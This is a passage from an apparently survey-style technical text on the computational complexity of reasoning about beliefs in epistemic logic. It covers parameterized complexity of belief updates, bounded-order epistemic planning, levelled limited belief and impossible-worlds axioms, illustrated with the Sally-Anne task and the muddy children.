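A modeller can limit any combination of these, which gives 128 versions of the problem. Van de Pol and colleagues settled 114 of them, and *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) settled the other 14.

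| What the modeller limits | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| The order of the question | No |
| Everything except the number of action models | No |
| The number of action models and the events in each | Yes |
| Agents, atoms, action models, length of preconditions and length of the question | Yes |

Of the 128 versions, only the 34 whose limits include one of the two combinations in the last rows are tractable. (The "No" answers assume that P and NP differ, and a similar conjecture about parameterised problems.) The first combination is tractable because it keeps n × eᵘ from growing too large. All the tractable versions limit the number of action models, and none needs a separate limit on order.

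Bolander and Lequen show how a question of low order can still be hard. They encode the tape of a computer as a chain of worlds, using the agents' beliefs only to link the worlds. Each action model carries out one step of the computation along every path it could take. Four agents are enough, and the final question, whether the computer has reached its accepting state on any path, has a fixed length.

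Conversely, a question of high order can be easy to answer. Two generals want to attack together but can communicate only through a messenger who may be caught. General i sends word that he will attack at dawn, general j sends back an acknowledgement, i acknowledges that, and so on. After n deliveries, a statement with n nested knowledge operators is true. For n = 3, one such statement is "i knows that j knows that i knows that i will attack". But the model has only n + 2 worlds, since each delivery adds just one.

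These results are compatible with the evidence that people find higher-order questions harder. They concern the worst case for an algorithm that can store the whole model, whereas a person may run out of memory on a model with 16 worlds. Order here is also a property of the question, and the agents themselves remain perfect reasoners, unlike agents of limited depth.

Van de Pol and colleagues assume that a mental ability cannot require more time than people have. They conclude that if updating beliefs about beliefs is intractable in general, people must be solving an easier version of it. Their results suggest that this version is easier because it involves few events with few alternatives, as in the Sally-Anne task, and not simply because it avoids deep nesting.

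### Planning with a limited order

A robot that has to warn a doctor about a fire, or keep a surprise party secret, must find a series of actions that gives the right people the right beliefs. This planning problem is undecidable in DEL, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a suitable plan exists. The difficulty is that a search through possible outcomes may never end, as with the generals, where every delivery creates a model that differs from all the earlier ones.

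Limiting the order helps here. In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) use the situation calculus, an older logic of action, and give each agent a theory of what actions do. A theory of order k includes the agent's view of the other agents' theories, which have order k − 1, and so on down to order 0. An agent therefore always assumes the others are at least one order below her, as in the model that Top and colleagues fitted to the card players.

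The proof of decidability uses regression, which rewrites a condition on the future as a condition on the present. For example, if Sally won't notice Anne moving the marble, "after the move, Sally believes the marble is in the box" becomes "Sally now believes the marble is in the box". Regression never raises the order of a condition above k. With finitely many agents and atoms, there are only finitely many conditions of order k that are not equivalent to each other. If there are N of these, any plan with more than N actions must repeat a condition, and the planner can cut out the actions in between. The planner therefore only needs to try plans of up to N actions.

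N is finite but enormous. Take two agents and one atom, p. At order 1, an agent's beliefs depend on whether she considers p possible and whether she considers ¬p possible, which gives 4 belief states. (The logic allows contradictory beliefs, so she may consider neither possible.) The truth value of p and the two agents' belief states give 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 situations. Each condition picks out a set of situations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, conditions. At order 2, an agent considers which of the 8 combinations of a truth value and the other agent's order-1 belief state are possible. This gives 2⁸ = 256 belief states, 2 × 256 × 256 = 131,072 situations and 2¹³¹⁰⁷² conditions, a number with over 39,000 digits. Feng and Lakemeyer's algorithm avoids listing them all by trying shorter plans first and dropping any plan whose condition is equivalent to one already found. It always finds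 a shortest plan if there is one, but decidability alone does not show that it will finish in a reasonable time.

The theories can also reproduce children's mistakes. In the Sally-Anne task, a child of order 0 assumes that Sally will look in the box if the marble is there. A child of order 1 assumes that Sally will look in the box if she believes the marble is there, and that she did not notice the move. Once Anne has moved the marble to the box, the order-0 child wrongly expects Sally to look there, while the order-1 child does not.

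Apart from the limit on order, these agents are perfect reasoners. They believe every tautology, and their beliefs are closed under known implication. They can also reason about their own beliefs to any depth, since only switches to another agent count towards the order. The modeller has to give up common knowledge, which involves every order at once. In return, she can leave the starting situation partly unspecified, whereas planning in DEL starts from a complete model.

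### Restricting what the modeller can say

A modeller can make planning easier still by restricting the formulas. The logic of Engesser and colleagues does not allow "and" or "or" inside a belief. Its basic statements are that an agent has a true belief about whether p, and that she has a "mere belief" about whether p, meaning a belief that does not amount to knowledge. Together they distinguish four cases:

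| | Mere belief | No mere belief |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Lucky belief | Knowledge |
| No true belief | False belief | No belief |

While Sally watches the marble, she knows where it is. When she leaves, her knowledge becomes a lucky belief. When Anne moves the marble, that belief becomes false, although nothing in Sally's mind has changed. If Sally later peeks through the window, she again knows where the marble is. In the attention models described earlier, by contrast, an agent who learned that her belief was false ended up believing everything.

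Basic statements can be nested, as in "Anne has a true belief about whether Sally has a mere belief about whether p", as long as no agent appears twice in a row. Engesser and colleagues prove that such statements are logically independent, so they can take any combination of truth values. The modeller can treat each one as an atom and use ordinary propositional logic, where satisfiability is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. Planning becomes PSPACE-complete, the same as for classical planning without beliefs.

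The logic limits nesting to two levels, which is enough for second-order false-belief tasks. The restriction on formulas is more awkward, because Anne cannot see that Sally is not watching the marble without also knowing whether Sally's belief about it is true by luck, false or absent. The logic also cannot describe an agent such as child b, who believes a disjunction but has not yet worked out which part is true.

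### Belief in levels

Limiting inference itself can reduce the modeller's work. *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) divides an agent's beliefs into levels. B₀φ means she believes φ with almost no reasoning, and each higher level adds conclusions. In the paper's models, a world can make an atom true, false or both. At level 0 the agent believes whatever has support at all her worlds, and each further level removes some of the worlds where an atom is both true and false.

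Removing these worlds has the same effect as one round of resolution, the rule that derives q from p ∨ q and ¬p. In each round, the agent combines every pair of clauses that she can. If child b starts with his usual three premises, he derives m_b ∨ m_c and m_a ∨ m_b in the first round and m_b in the second, so B₁m_b is false and B₂m_b is true. Everything that follows from his premises appears at some level.

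If the level and the question are fixed and each sentence in the agent's knowledge base is short, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether she believes the answer. But each round combines pairs of clauses, which can roughly square their number. A thousand clauses can become about a million after one round and a trillion after two, so the method is practical only for low levels.

The 2026 version adds beliefs about one's own beliefs without losing this result. At level k, an agent knows what she believes and does not believe at that level and below. If she does not believe φ at level k, she has no opinion at that level about whether she would believe it at a higher one, because finding out would require the extra reasoning. At level 1, child b knows that he has not worked out whether he is muddy, but not whether more thought would help. This describes unfinished reasoning more naturally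 than the unlimited introspection of standard DEL does.

It might seem harmless to add that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that she takes this for granted. But Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that this brings back full logical reasoning at level 0. Suppose an agent believes φ and nothing else, and φ implies ψ. If she came to believe ¬ψ, her beliefs would be inconsistent. She therefore believes, already at level 0, that she will not believe ¬ψ at level 1. The converse holds too, so

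φ implies ψ if and only if she believes B₀¬B₁¬ψ when φ is all she believes.

Computing her beliefs at level 0 would then let us decide whether one propositional formula implies another, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P equals NP. Lakemeyer and Levesque therefore leave the assumption out.

The logic covers only one agent. Its operators are labeled by level but not by agent, so it cannot express agent a's belief that agent b has reached level 1. The result therefore does not show that reasoning about other limited reasoners is tractable.

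### Lists of explicit beliefs

Logics that store explicit beliefs as lists of formulas, and contain nothing else, are easy to compute with. If the lists can contain any formulas, "a explicitly believes φ" can be true or false whatever else is on the list. We can therefore treat each such statement as an atom, so satisfiability is NP-complete for any number of agents and any amount of nesting. Checking an explicit belief in a given model only requires looking it up. The lack of restrictions that makes these logics easy to compute with also makes them weak, because they have no laws of belief to reason with.

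Adding an operator for implicit belief to an awareness logic removes the computational advantage of limiting the agents. The logic then contains all of standard epistemic logic, so its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-hard for two or more agents.

Satisfiability for implicit belief is also PSPACE-hard with Lorini's belief bases, even though they do not take arrows between worlds as basic, because they can reproduce any finite standard model. The modeller gives each world an extra atom as its name. Agent a's base at a world then contains one formula, a disjunction of the names of the worlds she considers possible there. If the common ground allows only the states built this way, a's implicit beliefs are the same as her beliefs in the standard model.

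Belief bases also make model checking look harder, because they describe a situation more briefly. Suppose a's base contains only the formula α and the common ground rules nothing out. Then she implicitly believes a formula φ about the facts exactly when α implies φ, and deciding this is as hard as the problem that arose from assuming consistency. Model checking in standard epistemic logic is in P, but the input must list every world. With 30 atoms there can be more than a billion worlds, whereas the base may fit on one line.

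### Axioms for impossible worlds

Modellers also want axioms, so they can prove general facts about limited agents without building models one by one. In standard DEL, the usual method is to rewrite a formula step by step until it contains no events. For example, [p]K_a p becomes p → K_a[p]p and then p → K_a(p → p), which is valid, so a complete set of axioms for static knowledge can prove it.

The last step replaces [p]p by the equivalent formula p → p inside a's knowledge. This is safe only if knowledge is closed under equivalence, so the standard method depends on logical omniscience. Solaki points out that an agent who considers impossible worlds learns p when someone announces it, but may not know the tautology p → p. So in Solaki's logic the original formula is valid but the rewritten one is not.

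Solaki gets round this by translating her models into structures without impossible worlds. (An earlier result by the logician Heinrich Wansing went the other way and turned awareness models into models with impossible worlds.) At each possible world, the new structure stores two sets of formulas. One contains the formulas that are true at every impossible world the agent considers, and the other contains those that are true at least at one. If Lφ means that φ is true at all the possible worlds she considers, and Iφ means that φ is in the first set, then

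Kφ ↔ (Lφ ∧ Iφ).

The same formulas are true in the translated structures as in the original models. To describe inferences, Solaki adds an operator for each rule ρ that refers to the list ρ would produce. Whether Iφ will be true after the agent applies ρ depends on what these future lists contain, whether she has the rule and whether she has enough resources to apply it. These conditions can be stated without mentioning the inference as an event, so the rewriting method works again.

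The resulting axioms are complete but unattractive. Solaki acknowledges that the parts of the translated structures lack the intuitive meaning of the original models. An impossible world represented a situation the agent had not yet recognised as impossible, but the translation leaves only sets of formulas in its place. Several axioms just describe how one list leads to another. The completeness proof also applies to what she calls non-standard versions of the translated structures, a qualification that the standard logic of announcements does not need.

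The method has to be extended for each new kind of event. Announcements need another operator, which treats an announcement as an implication at impossible worlds, even though these worlds need not be closed under logical consequence. Solaki also limits announcements to statements about the facts. An announcement such as "b does not know whether he is muddy" would require an account of how a limited agent takes in information about someone else's knowledge.
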